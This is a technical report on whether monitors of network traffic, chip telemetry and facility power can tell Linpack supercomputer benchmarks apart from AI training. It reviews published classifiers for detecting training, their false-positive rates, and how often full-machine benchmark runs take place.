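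McDougall and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by measuring only occasional kernels on each GPU and combining the results from many GPUs. In their simulation of 100,000 GPUs, the average slowdown was 0.045%. The method should suit a large Linpack or training job, because thousands of chips run the same kernels and each would need to contribute only a few samples. But Penrose combines its samples into histograms, which discard their order. To see Linpack's work shrink or its number format change at the end, a verifier would also have to record when each sample was taken.

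## How does its network traffic differ?

Linpack and AI training send data between servers at similar average rates, according to calculations. They differ in which chips exchange data, how the rate changes during a run, and how much traffic stays inside a server. Linpack traffic volumes have to be calculated from matrix sizes and run times because nobody appears to have published a traffic record of a full run.

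### The process grid

A Linpack program distributes its matrix over a grid of processes with P rows and Q columns, usually with one accelerator per process. It divides the matrix into square blocks, with NB entries on each side, and assigns them to the processes in a repeating pattern. With three grid columns, the blocks in the top row of the matrix go to the first, second and third process of the top grid row, then to the first again. The next row of blocks goes to the next grid row, and after the last grid row the pattern starts again at the top. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, the documentation of the standard version of HPL, calls this layout block-cyclic.

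The layout also determines which processes exchange data. All blocks in one row of the matrix belong to the same row of the process grid, and the same holds for columns. During the factorization, a process therefore exchanges matrix data only with processes in its own grid row and column. On a 316 by 316 grid, which has about 100,000 processes, each process has 630 possible partners.

### Messages in one Linpack step

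HPL-MxP has the simpler pattern. *Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks* describes a version that Lu, Matheson and colleagues wrote for two US supercomputers. Each step starts when the process that owns the next diagonal block factorizes it and broadcasts the result to every process in its row and column. The processes in that column then compute the panel of L, and those in that row compute the block row of U.

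Both groups convert their results from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and broadcast them. The pieces of L travel along the grid rows and the pieces of U along the grid columns. Every process then has exactly the parts of L and U it needs to update its own blocks of the trailing matrix without further messages.

HPL also has to find pivots and swap rows. For each of the NB columns in a panel, the P processes that hold the panel compare their largest entries in a small collective. Aurora's HPL run did this search for each of its 28.8 million columns, averaging about 1,800 per second. After finishing a panel, HPL applies the same swaps to the rest of the matrix. In AMD's version, described in *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures*, the displaced rows go to the processes that held the pivot rows, and every process in a grid column then collects its part of the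 new block row.

The swaps add little data but many message delays. Averaged over a grid column, the displaced rows amount to about 1/P of what each process receives as its part of the block row, where P is the number of grid rows. Netlib's *HPL pdlaswp01N*, which documents one swapping routine, estimates log₂(P) + P − 1 message delays per step, plus two to three times the time needed to transfer the block row once. With the 162 grid rows in Aurora's run, that would be about 168 delays. Goto and colleagues reserved one of the four network cards on each of Aurora's processors for swaps and used the other three for broadcasts, so a counter on each card could record the two kinds of traffic separately.

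HPL-MxP's refinement phase uses the network much less than its factorization phase. In Lu and colleagues' version, each round of refinement multiplies the original matrix by the current solution and combines the partial results in a single global sum, which produces a list with one number per unknown. For their run on part of Frontier, with 20.6 million unknowns, the list would be 165 MB. The calculated traffic during the factorization is about 4.9 terabytes received by each process. GMRES, the refinement method that Dongarra and Luszczek recommend, also needs global sums of a few numbers, which carry almost no data but make every process wait.

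### Messages in one training step

Training software can divide the work in several ways at once, and each produces its own traffic. If several copies of the model process different examples, they combine their gradients with an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums the gradients and gives every copy the total. An all-reduce can be split into a reduce-scatter, which gives each chip the total for one share of the gradients, and an all-gather, which sends all the shares to every chip. Developers who store only part of the weights on each chip use the two operations separately, with an all-gather to collect a layer's weights and a reduce-scatter to combine its gradients.

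Developers can also place successive layers on different chips in a pipeline. Each stage sends its results directly to the next, and the gradients pass back through the stages in reverse order. Developers can also split each layer's matrices among a few chips, which must combine their partial results several times per layer.

Mixture-of-experts models add an all-to-all exchange. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In the exchange, every chip sends different tokens to every other chip in its group and later gets the results back. The amount of data sent depends on which experts receive the tokens, so it varies more between steps than the other traffic does.

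In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) describe a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s, eight per server, that has run benchmarks and a large training test. In one test, they trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 256 chips. They used four copies of the model, divided each into 16 pipeline stages, and split the layers of each stage among four chips.

At the reported speed, a training step would take about 11.6 seconds, much longer than the one or two seconds usually assumed in models of training power. The next table shows the calculated traffic, assuming GPT-3's usual dimensions (2,048 tokens per sequence and 12,288 numbers per token). Results passed between chips take 2 bytes per number, and gradients take 2 or 4 bytes.

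| Traffic | Type of exchange | Received per chip and step | Average rate | Main path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between pipeline stages | Point-to-point | 39 GB | 3.3 GB/s | Network |
| Gradients of the four copies | All-reduce | 8–16 GB | 0.7–1.4 GB/s | Network |
| Within split layers | All-gather and reduce-scatter | About 460 GB | 40 GB/s | Links inside the server |

Konishi and colleagues measured how long communication took, not how much data it moved. Communication made up 16.4% of the step, and point-to-point transfers took 91% of the time spent in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. Exchanges within layers took 5% of the NCCL time, even though by calculation they moved about ten times as much data as all the other traffic combined. This is probably because the links inside a server are much faster than the network, and because the time a pipeline stage spends waiting for data counts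 as communication.

### How much data Linpack moves

Suppose a process sends each matrix entry as b bytes. When the trailing matrix has m rows, each process receives 1/P of the panel and 1/Q of the block row, both of which contain about m × NB entries:

data per step = b × NB × m × (1/P + 1/Q)

As m falls from n to zero in steps of NB, the values of NB × m add up to about n²/2. Over the whole run, each process therefore receives

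data per process = (b × n² / 2) × (1/P + 1/Q)

On a square grid of p processes, P and Q both equal √p, and the result is b × n² / √p. Other shapes need more traffic. SAKURAONE's HPL run used a 16 by 49 grid, which by this formula needs 16% more traffic than a 28 by 28 grid with the same number of processes.

In the run-length example of 100,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each, every chip would receive 22.8 terabytes during a run of either benchmark. HPL-MxP would take an hour, for an average of 6.3 GB/s per chip, and HPL would take 67 minutes, for an average of 5.7 GB/s. These averages don't depend on the size of the cluster. With 100 times as many chips, each would receive ten times as much data over a run ten times as long.

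The average data rate depends on the software. Lu and colleagues stored the matrix in 32-bit numbers but sent its panels in 16-bit. On the example cluster, this would halve the data each chip receives but shorten the run by more than half, to 21 minutes, so the average would rise to 8.9 GB/s.

The same formula gives averages for real runs. All the figures in this table are calculated from published matrix sizes, grids and scores.

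| Run | Hardware per process | Received per process | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURAONE, HPL | One H100 | 2.4 TB | 6.2 GB/s |
| SAKURAONE, HPL-MxP | One H100 | 0.33–0.65 TB | 6–12 GB/s |
| Part of Frontier, HPL-MxP | Half an MI250X | 4.9 TB | 2.0 GB/s |
| Aurora, HPL | One GPU | 30 TB | 1.9 GB/s |
| Aurora, HPL-MxP | Three GPUs | 49 TB | 4.4 GB/s |

SAKURAONE's HPL-MxP result is a range because the run used an 8-bit mode, which the current rules exclude, and the program may have sent either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. SAKURAONE's HPL average is close to the example, as expected, because both are based on similar chips at similar speeds. The rates on Frontier and Aurora are lower, mainly because each accelerator worked more slowly.

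### How the rate changes during a run

The data per step shrinks in proportion to m, the width of the trailing matrix, while the time per step shrinks with m². The rate of traffic is therefore proportional to 1/m, and it rises as the matrix shrinks. At constant computing speed, the rate after time t in a run of length T is

rate = starting rate × (1 − t/T)^(−1/3)

In the HPL-MxP example, each chip would receive 4.2 GB/s at the start, 5.3 GB/s halfway through and 8.4 GB/s with an eighth of the time left. Training traffic doesn't rise like this, because each step sends nearly the same amount of data as the one before.

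The formula becomes less reliable late in the run. A network port that can receive 50 GB/s, like those on SAKURAONE, could in theory keep up until the last few seconds of the hour, but broadcasts seldom reach the port's full speed, and delays start to matter much earlier. On Aurora, computing speed fell once row swaps took longer than multiplication. From then on, the traffic might level off or decline, and in HPL-MxP it should drop sharply when refinement begins.

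That drop may be easiest to detect on a small cluster. SAKURAONE's HPL-MxP run took a calculated 52 seconds, including 33 for factorization. Most of the other 19 seconds was presumably spent on refinement. If so, the network would have been lightly loaded for more than a third of the run.

### Monitoring a single server

The most useful comparison for a single server is between its internal traffic and the data it receives from the network. If a server's eight chips form a patch of the grid two rows high and four columns wide, several of them need the same pieces of L or U. Each piece has to enter the server only once, and the chips can then pass it among themselves. Lu and colleagues' formula for the data a server has to exchange over the network counts every panel at full size. Halving the result to allow for the shrinking matrix gives 2.4 GB/s per chip from the network in the HPL-MxP example,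 and leaves 3.9 GB/s for the links inside the server.

If the eight chips all sit in one grid column instead, network traffic is 3.6 GB/s and internal traffic is 2.8 GB/s. Across the two layouts, internal traffic is 0.8 to 1.6 times network traffic. The operator controls the layout, since Nvidia's HPL-MxP program has settings for the shape of the grid and the order in which processes fill it.

In the GPT-3 test, the calculated ratio of internal to network traffic is between eight and ten. Konishi and colleagues also measured traffic, sent and received combined, in two jobs from a language-model project on the same cluster. In the first job, the internal links carried 502 GB/s per chip and the busiest network port carried 22.6 GB/s, a ratio of 22. In the second, the figures were 114.5 and 18.9 GB/s, a ratio of six. These ratios are approximate because the internal readings were momentary and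 the port readings were averages over about a minute.

Training can produce a high ratio of traffic within servers to traffic between them even if the developer doesn't split layers among chips. If the developer divides only the examples among the chips and the all-reduce passes data around a ring, the data crosses seven internal links in each eight-chip server for every link to another server. Mixture-of-experts training can have a low ratio. If the experts are spread evenly over 64 chips in eight servers, only seven of the other 63 chips are in the same server as any given chip, so most of the all-to-all traffic goes between servers. A high ratio is therefore good evidence against Linpack, but a low one could come from either workload.

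### Monitoring traffic between racks

A monitor between racks misses this internal traffic, and the amount it records depends heavily on where the operator places each process. If a rack holds 64 chips in an 8-by-8 patch of the grid, each chip in the HPL-MxP example accounts for 0.8 GB/s of the data entering the rack, compared with 3.2 GB/s if the chips form a single column. Training traffic between racks also depends on whether neighbouring pipeline stages share a rack. The average rate is therefore weak evidence, but the slow rise during a Linpack run should remain visible in either arrangement.

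Other jobs can obscure the rise. Konishi and colleagues could not attribute their switch readings to individual jobs, partly because a six-server job was running on the same switches. A benchmark avoids this problem only if it occupies the whole machine.

Some proposals would control the connections instead of measuring traffic. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips, which could help verify how a cluster is connected and, if regulations required it, limit how many chips can work together. Such a limit would affect a full-machine Linpack run as much as a large training run, because both need fast connections among all their chips.

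### Counting bytes on every link

Standard network hardware already counts traffic. On InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers, counters record the bytes and packets each link sends and receives, according to *Cross-layer Visualization and Profiling of Network and I/O Communication for HPC Clusters* (2021). Reading these counters requires administrator access, so a verifier would need the operator's cooperation.

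Average link rates would not distinguish HPL from AI training. In the GPT-3 test, each chip received an estimated 4 to 5 GB/s from the network. The same calculation gives roughly 2 to 5 GB/s for SAKURAONE's HPL run, depending on how the processes were placed. Rates can also differ a lot between ports in a single training job. In one job that Konishi and colleagues measured, six of a server's ports reached about 18.9 GB/s, while the other two stayed near 8 GB/s.

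Training has nothing similar to HPL's pivot searches, but they would be hard to find in packet counts. On Aurora, the process at the start of a grid row had to send a panel piece of about 546 MB in the first step, or 133,000 packets of 4 KB. The pivot searches for that panel would add only about 3,000 small messages per process, and only in one of the 342 grid columns at a time.

The rise in traffic is more promising, but it appears slowly. In the hour-long example, the rate would increase by only 3% in the first five minutes and by 26% in the first half hour. A verifier who also had power readings could calculate how much data the chips receive per unit of energy. Late in a Linpack run, power falls while traffic should rise or at least fall more slowly, so this ratio increases. In training, the ratio changes within each step but should stay nearly constant from hour to hour.

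Counts for each pair of chips would show more, because they could reveal the groups that exchange data. SAKURAONE's HPL run had grid rows of 49 processes and columns of 16, while its GPT-3 test had groups of four chips and pipelines of 16 stages. But a broadcast can also travel around a ring, with each process passing the data to its neighbour, much as chips do in a ring all-reduce. Lu and colleagues found that ring broadcasts improved HPL-MxP's overall performance by 20 to 34% on Frontier but reduced it by 2 to 12% on Summit.

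The pattern can also change with the software version. *Optimizing Communication in 2D Grid-Based MPI Applications at Exascale* (Lu, Sao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for a later version of the same program that sends data in chunks and blends the row and column broadcasts. A detector trained on one broadcast method might therefore fail on another. The direction of traffic could help distinguish Linpack from pipeline-parallel training, where results travel forward and equally large gradients travel back, because a simple ring broadcast sends data in one direction only. It would not distinguish Linpack from training that uses a ring all-reduce, which can also run in one direction.

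A monitor that could identify the type of collective would have clearer evidence, since broadcasts of large panels dominate Linpack and are uncommon in training. Identifying the communication library would not be enough. *Cyclotron* (2026) reports that Nvidia's library for dense matrix problems uses broadcasts from NCCL, which training software also uses. Traffic just before a benchmark could also be misleading. Goto and colleagues ran network tests before large jobs on Aurora, including all-to-all exchanges, which mixture-of-experts training relies on.

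No published classifier based on network counters appears to include Linpack among its workloads. *Minos* (2026) classifies a mix of scientific programs and AI workloads, including the training of a language model with seven billion weights, but it uses their power and performance rather than their network traffic. The difference in traffic could be tested directly on a cluster like SAKURAONE by running HPL, HPL-MxP and training in turn and recording the traffic at the same ports.

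## How have training detectors handled dense matrix multiplication?

As far as their papers show, researchers have tested training detectors on dense matrix multiplication (GEMM) only by running it in a simple loop on one chip. In the most direct test, a classifier that used a chip's supply current raised no alarm during almost an hour of non-AI work that included GEMM. Detection from a building's power meter looks less reliable, because every rule in the study that tried it misclassified a simulated non-AI load with a training-like rhythm as training. The table lists the workload closest to Linpack in each recent study.

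| Study | Signal | Closest workload to Linpack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once per second | Scientific programs such as Fourier transforms | 3.06% false positives over all non-training work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one H200 | Four GEMM loops | 97% accuracy over all workloads |
| Kimpson, training classifier | Current of one H200 | Dense GEMM, mixed with other non-AI work | No alarms in 0.95 hours |
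| Kimpson, check for undeclared work | Current of one H200 | The same recordings | In alarm 99.8% of the time |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | Non-AI loop with a training-like cycle | Labelled as training in 100% of traces |

### Earlier work on supercomputers

Supercomputing researchers had already worked on the related problem of identifying the program a machine is running from the power it draws. In one early comparison, researchers examined the power traces of several supercomputer workloads by eye and could tell some classes apart, but a broad class of CPU-intensive programs looked the same as Linpack.

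Later studies replaced visual inspection with algorithms. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert used a single power sensor for a whole rack to identify the programs running on it. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues proposed using power analysis to monitor workloads without interfering with them. A later system for the Summit supercomputer grouped more than 60,000 jobs from 2021 by the shape of their power profiles. It could then predict whether a new job resembled a known group or none of them.

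As Kimpson points out, such studies assume an operator who does not try to hide anything, which is reasonable for a genuine benchmark. A system that has Linpack among its known programs can also identify it directly, without first checking whether it resembles training. The Summit system grouped the profiles of finished jobs, so it could in principle use Linpack's late decline in power, which a detector that examines only a few seconds of data at a time would miss.

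Early classifiers for AI work are less informative about Linpack. Ansari cites 95% accuracy for classifiers that identified AI training across ten model architectures, using data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset. But the first labelled jobs released for that dataset were mainly AI workloads, and its creators planned to add scientific applications later. A classifier can do well on such data without having to distinguish dense scientific programs from AI training.

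### Chip telemetry and scientific programs

The telemetry study by Rahman and Tajdari covers a much broader mix of workloads. It includes 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 non-AI runs. The non-AI runs are 65 of scientific programs, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of idle chips and 14 of other kinds.

Rahman and Tajdari give two examples of the scientific programs: the fast Fourier transform and n-body simulation, which calculates the forces between many objects. They do not mention matrix multiplication, and neither example is a good substitute for it. A Fourier transform does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed usually limits it. An n-body simulation does far more arithmetic per number, but normally outside the tensor cores.

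Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It uses 166 statistics calculated from a short window of telemetry, including the average and spread of each reading, how strongly power and utilization repeat after a delay, and how quickly memory use grows. When tested on runs kept out of its training data, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

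That false-positive rate combines all the non-training work, most of which was inference. Scientific programs accounted for 12% of the non-training runs. If they also supplied 12% of the data, the classifier could have flagged about a quarter of the scientific data as training, made no other false positives, and still had an overall rate of 3.06%. This is an extreme case, not an estimate, but it shows that the overall rate is a poor guide to the rate for any one type of program.

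New runs are also an easier test than new programs, because the training data can include other runs of the same program. Rahman and Tajdari ran a harder test, leaving one undisguised workload at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy on the missing workload was 97.6%. But there were about 90 such workloads, so if the classifier always got one of them wrong, the average would fall by only about one percentage point. The classifier seems to handle new hardware better than new programs, since its accuracy was at least 99.4% on each type of GPU when it was trained only on the other eight.

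The version intended for deployment has two stages, and the first could mistake Linpack for AI. This stage separates AI from non-AI work and relies heavily on levels such as peak memory use and power draw. HPL-MxP fills the memory and keeps power high, so it has the levels that the classifier treats as signs of AI. The second stage uses changes over time instead of absolute levels. Rahman and Tajdari fitted it only to training and inference, so if the benchmark passed as AI, it would get one of those two labels. The published results do not show which one.

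Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training. On an H100, they tried 286 inference settings, including image recognition, prompt processing and text generation. Of these, 101 fell within the range of intensities they had measured for training. Prompt processing in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, while text generation was limited by memory.

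None of the 286 settings was a Linpack program or a plain GEMM loop. But the result fits the earlier calculation that HPL-MxP's main update can have about the same intensity as the multiplications in a transformer. A detector therefore has to use changes in the readings over time, as Rahman and Tajdari concluded for inference.

Each of their experiments ran on a single server with up to eight GPUs, so no workload exchanged data between servers. They also acknowledge that real data centers run a wider variety of programs than they tested.

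### Matrix multiplication measured with a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads include four matrix multiplication (GEMM) loops on an H200. Two use the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, one uses 8-bit integers, and one is labelled "tall", presumably for tall, narrow matrices. They made ten five-second recordings of each loop. The FP16 and BF16 loops are close to the operation that takes up most of an HPL-MxP run.

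Like the telemetry classifier, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier first separates AI from non-AI work and then training from inference. But none of its 30 features depends on signal strength. Most describe how the signal's power is distributed across frequencies, and the others describe how the current rises, falls and repeats. High power alone therefore cannot make a GEMM loop look like training. The loop also lacks the brief, quieter weight update that they found made training easiest to recognize.

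The complete set contains 930 recordings of ordinary workloads, including 40 of GEMM loops. Average accuracy was 96.6%, or about 32 errors. Gargiulo and Kulp also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its recordings that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are correct, and the macro average weights the three classes equally.

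These two figures do not show how many GEMM recordings the classifier got wrong. By calculation, both would result if all 32 errors were inference recordings labelled as training, or if the classifier labelled 13 non-AI recordings as training and 19 inference recordings as non-AI. If those 13 were all recordings of GEMM loops, a third of the GEMM recordings would be false positives. Gargiulo and Kulp have released the recordings, so a researcher could rerun the classifier and count the errors for each loop.

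The tests always used AI models absent from the training data. Grouping the recordings by AI model does not by itself ensure that the non-AI programs in the tests were also absent, so the classifier may have been trained on other recordings of the same GEMM loop.

The inference recordings are indirect evidence that GEMM alone does not trigger the detector. Each one is a series of forward passes with the same batch size as in training, without word-by-word text generation. Matrix multiplication should dominate these passes, as it does in the forward part of a training step. A classifier that labelled all GEMM-heavy work as training would have misclassified most of these recordings, and its overall accuracy would have been far below 97%.

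Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to catch weight updates too brief for the main classifier to detect. It can change a label from inference to training if the current dips sharply and more than half of the signal's power during the dip is below 10 kHz. Linpack can cause dips when a chip waits for data, but the frequency condition should exclude most of these because an idle chip's current is mainly high-frequency noise. A short phase of memory-limited work inside a Linpack step might look more like a weight update, but the rule would apply only if the classifier had already mislabeled the benchmark as AI inference.

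Making a detector more sensitive to disguised training can cause false positives. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of this classifier from the released recordings and applied them to new measurements of prompt processing. The version trained only on ordinary workloads flagged 2.4% of the windows as training, while the version also trained on disguised training runs flagged all of them.

Arithmetic speed limits both prompt processing and Linpack, so this result raises concern about benchmarks too. But Kimpson's comparison did not include GEMM loops. The rebuilt classifier was also less accurate than the original on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, at 91% instead of 97%. The new measurements used a different sampling rate and no filter against high-frequency distortion.

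### Training and undeclared work

Kimpson's main experiment compared a training classifier with a check for undeclared work. The classifier estimates whether a chip is training a model. The check determines whether the chip's electrical current matches the work its operator declared. The classifier can therefore label a GEMM program harmless while the check flags the same program as a violation.

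Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was processing prompts, generating text and idling. Separate non-AI recordings contained dense matrix multiplication (GEMM), programs limited by memory speed, and periodic loads. On the day reserved for testing, four non-AI runs lasted 0.95 hours in total, averaging about 14 minutes each. GEMM accounts for only part of that time, and the published results combine all four runs.

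Both detectors scored five-second windows, with a new window starting every second. An alarm began when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold and ended after five consecutive windows scored below it.

The classifier followed Gargiulo and Kulp's two-stage design and had learned from labelled examples of training, inference and non-AI work recorded on earlier days. It raised no alarms during the 0.95 hours. Kimpson's method had set the threshold to zero, so the classifier flagged any window that the first stage labelled as AI if even one of the second stage's 500 trees voted for training. For it to raise no alarms at that setting, either the first stage must have labelled nearly all the windows as non-AI or the second stage must have found almost none with even one vote for training.

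The test was short, however, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate could be as high as 3.2 alarms per hour, at 95% confidence. The same classifier raised three alarms in less than half an hour of ordinary text generation.

The check for undeclared work used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each window. Unusual windows need few splits and get high scores. Kimpson fitted the forest only to permitted work (the three declared kinds), with no examples of training or non-AI work, and set the threshold using separate recordings of text generation and idling.

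During the 0.95 hours of non-AI work, this check was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson counts these alarms as correct because the operator had not declared the work. An operator who declares only text generation and then runs GEMM has departed from the declaration without training anything. The classifier also correctly raised no alarm, since the chip was not training.

An alarm from the check does not make training the likely explanation, because GEMM and the other non-AI programs scored between 0.66 and 0.71, the same range as training. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

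A verifier who uses this check can solve this by adding the benchmark to the declared work and recording examples of it beforehand. Kimpson did the equivalent for prompt processing. When the recordings used to fit the forest included no prompt processing, the check flagged all of it. When the recordings included some, the check flagged one window out of 170, although these were the same windows used to fit the forest.

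Reference recordings from one day may not be enough. In a smaller test, the monitor flagged 29% of the text generation from other days when its reference came from a single session. A Linpack reference would also have to cover the whole run, because the monitor scores each five-second window separately and would otherwise treat the late phases as undeclared.

Adding Linpack to the reference could also make the check less sensitive to training. The alarm threshold was 0.629, and the lowest training score was only slightly higher, at about 0.66. If the forest learned to accept a GEMM-heavy benchmark, some training might score below the threshold. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a verifier would have to do so before relying on that reference.

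### Tracking a wandering cadence

Kimpson and colleagues search a building's total power draw for the cadence of training steps. Their method tracks that cadence as it drifts, because the drift makes a search for one fixed frequency work poorly.

The method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It considers 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each 0.0625 Hz wide. It then compares every bin with the typical level in the same frame:

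contrast = ln(power in the bin / median power across all bins)

A path through the frames selects one bin from each. Its score is

score = (sum of contrasts − number of bins moved) / number of frames

Suppose a rhythm is e² times, or about 7.4 times, as strong as the median in every frame. Its contrast is 2, so a path that stays in the same bin scores 2. If the rhythm moves to the next bin once during the five minutes, a path that follows it incurs a penalty of 1/36 and still scores 1.97. Random noise also has strong bins in each frame, but they are usually far apart, so a path that jumps between them loses most of its gain to penalties.

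The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying every combination, by working through the frames in order and keeping only the best path to each bin. Kimpson and colleagues then compare the score with a threshold of about 0.91, which they set so that 1% of simulated facilities running mainly inference would score above it.

In simulations of undisguised training, the tracker detected at least 96% of runs, even when the cadence wandered by 1.5 Hz. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the average cadence was steady, but only 23% when the cadence wandered by 0.4 Hz. The tracker is effective because it tolerates drift, but this also makes it less able to exclude Linpack, whose cadence rises. On a machine like Aurora, that rise could be less than one bin in five minutes.

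### False positives from other rhythms

Kimpson and colleagues also tested loads that have the rhythm of training but do not train a model. They built two classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other measures of rhythm, and a third, a random forest, that used the shape of the power signal. All three perfectly separated simulated training from simulated inference.

The three classifiers were then tested on five loads that were not training in the ordinary sense, with 200 traces of each. One was a non-AI program that repeated a training-like cycle. The others included an inference service with regular bursts of requests and an oscillation in a chip's power controller. All three classifiers labelled the non-AI program as training in 100% of its traces, to the nearest percentage point. The lowest rate across all five loads was 97%.

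The result for the non-AI program partly reflects how Kimpson and colleagues simulated it. They took their model of training and spread each change in power over half a second. The test therefore shows that the classifiers label a slightly smoother version of the training cycle as training, but not that any real GEMM program has such a cycle. A continuous GEMM loop keeps power nearly constant, so the tracker should have no cycle to follow.

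The paper's more general argument applies to Linpack regardless of how the simulation was built. If two programs produce the same pattern of power, no detector that measures only power can tell them apart. The power level does not help either, because power is operations per second multiplied by energy per operation, and the meter measures only the product.

A false positive therefore depends on whether Linpack's power draw has a clear rhythm in the band. The rhythm need not be large, because the tracker compares it with the other fluctuations, not with total power. In the earlier illustration, a brief pause in each Linpack step causes a swing with an amplitude of 0.6% of full power. With the meter noise that Kimpson and colleagues assume and an otherwise constant load, a steady rhythm of that size would have a contrast of about 4 to 5, far above the threshold.

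Real loads are less steady. In the simulated training traces, fluctuations at other frequencies were about a thousand times as strong as the meter noise. Fluctuations that strong in a Linpack run would completely hide the same rhythm.

A GPU's power controller can also produce an oscillation, which Kimpson and colleagues measured at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100. It appeared when the load varied, but not when the chip was idle or under constant load. Linpack's changing phases might therefore trigger it, while a steady GEMM loop would not.

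The controllers on different chips should oscillate out of step, so Kimpson and colleagues expect the combined signal from the controllers to weaken relative to that of synchronized training as a cluster grows. They suggest that a verifier could keep a list of known hardware rhythms for each facility. Linpack's rhythm would be harder to list because it depends on the panel width and changes during the run.

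### What a GEMM loop leaves out

A GEMM loop on a single chip repeats a multiplication of fixed size. It lacks the panel factorizations, shrinking matrix, final refinement and network traffic of a full HPL-MxP run.

The loop is therefore probably an easier case for a detector than a complete run. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognizes training largely by a short, quieter phase between periods of intense computation. Linpack also has short phases between its large multiplications, and they take up more of each step towards the end. Early in the run, look-ahead overlaps much of this other work with the multiplications, so the current may look more like the loop's. A classifier might therefore raise an alarm only near the end of a benchmark.

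The loop was also easier to recognize in Kimpson's experiment because the classifier had trained on non-AI recordings from earlier days, and these included GEMM. A Linpack run would be new to the classifier unless a verifier added labelled Linpack recordings to its training data.

Running HPL-MxP on the same kind of chip, with the same probe, would supply some of the missing evidence with little work. By calculation, a matrix that filled 90% of an H200's 141 GB of memory at 2 bytes per entry would have about 252,000 columns. At 400 × 10¹² operations per second, factorizing it would take 27 seconds. With panels of 4,096 columns, the factorization would have 62 steps, and the first would last 1.3 seconds.

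One run of the benchmark would fill only about five separate five-second windows, so researchers would have to repeat it many times to measure a false-positive rate. Recordings of these runs would include the panel factorizations, the shrinking matrix and the iterative refinement. Researchers would have to run the benchmark across several servers to capture the waits caused by network traffic.

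## How often do such runs take place on large clusters?

Operators seem to run Linpack on a whole supercomputer mainly when it is new, to check the vendor's work and compete for a place in the rankings. Once researchers start using the machine, benchmarking takes time from their projects. Full-machine runs appear to be even rarer on AI clusters, but some operators routinely test individual servers with programs that keep the chips just as busy.

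### Runs behind published scores

TOP500 releases a list every June and November. A score stays on the list until the operator submits a better one or faster machines push the system off, so a system on the latest list may not have run the benchmark recently. Aurora's HPL score dates from May 2024 and has now appeared on six lists. Goto and colleagues explain that Aurora's full-system submissions stopped after November 2024, when Argonne began giving that machine time to scientific projects.

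The number of new entries is a better guide to how often these runs take place. The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the total. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes this as the lowest number ever by a wide margin. The list a year earlier had 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*.

According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the last system on the June 2026 list had ranked 475th six months earlier, so at least 25 new or upgraded systems had moved in above it. The true number is probably higher, because any machine that left the list made room for another.

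Operators also submit new scores for machines already on the list. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) mentions new HPL measurements of El Capitan and of JUPITER Booster, a German supercomputer. El Capitan's score rose from 1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the June 2025 list to 1.809 × 10¹⁸.

There are fewer new HPL-MxP results. A new result from SoftBank's CHIE-4 took fifth place in November 2025, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*. By June 2026 it had dropped to seventh, behind new results from LineShine and from HPC7, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni. Other leading scores are older. El Capitan's HPL-MxP entry still lists the core count from the June 2025 HPL list, which predates Livermore's rerun of HPL on a slightly larger configuration.

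| List | New systems | Known new HPL scores for systems already listed | Known new HPL-MxP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| June 2026 | At least 25, including upgrades | Not known | 2 |
| November 2026 | 27 | None in the top ten | Not known |

These add up to at least 102 full-machine runs for three lists. Of these, 99 were HPL runs, or 33 per list. With 500 systems on each list, that is one new HPL score per system every seven or eight years. Most machines probably get only one score, when they are new.

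Most of these runs were also short, because most of the machines were small. By The Next Platform's figures, the 45 new systems of November 2025 had a combined peak speed only about half of El Capitan's, and 11 had no accelerators. A Hewlett Packard Enterprise system with Nvidia H200s ranked 392nd on that month's TOP500 list, and its matrix size and score imply a run of just under four minutes.

The total is a lower bound because many operators never submit a score. The Next Platform gives China's national laboratories and a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois as examples, and notes that operators may still run HPL when they first test machines that aren't on the list.

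### Trial runs before a record

A published score usually follows a series of attempts, and operators seldom say how many. Aurora is the best-documented case. Its benchmarking team ran three campaigns, timed for the conferences where TOP500 releases its lists. The first produced an HPL score on 5,439 nodes in November 2023. The second produced HPL and HPL-MxP scores on 9,234 nodes in May 2024, and the third produced an HPL-MxP score on 9,500 nodes in November 2024. These four runs took an estimated 14 hours in total, assuming the earlier runs filled the same share of memory as the later ones.

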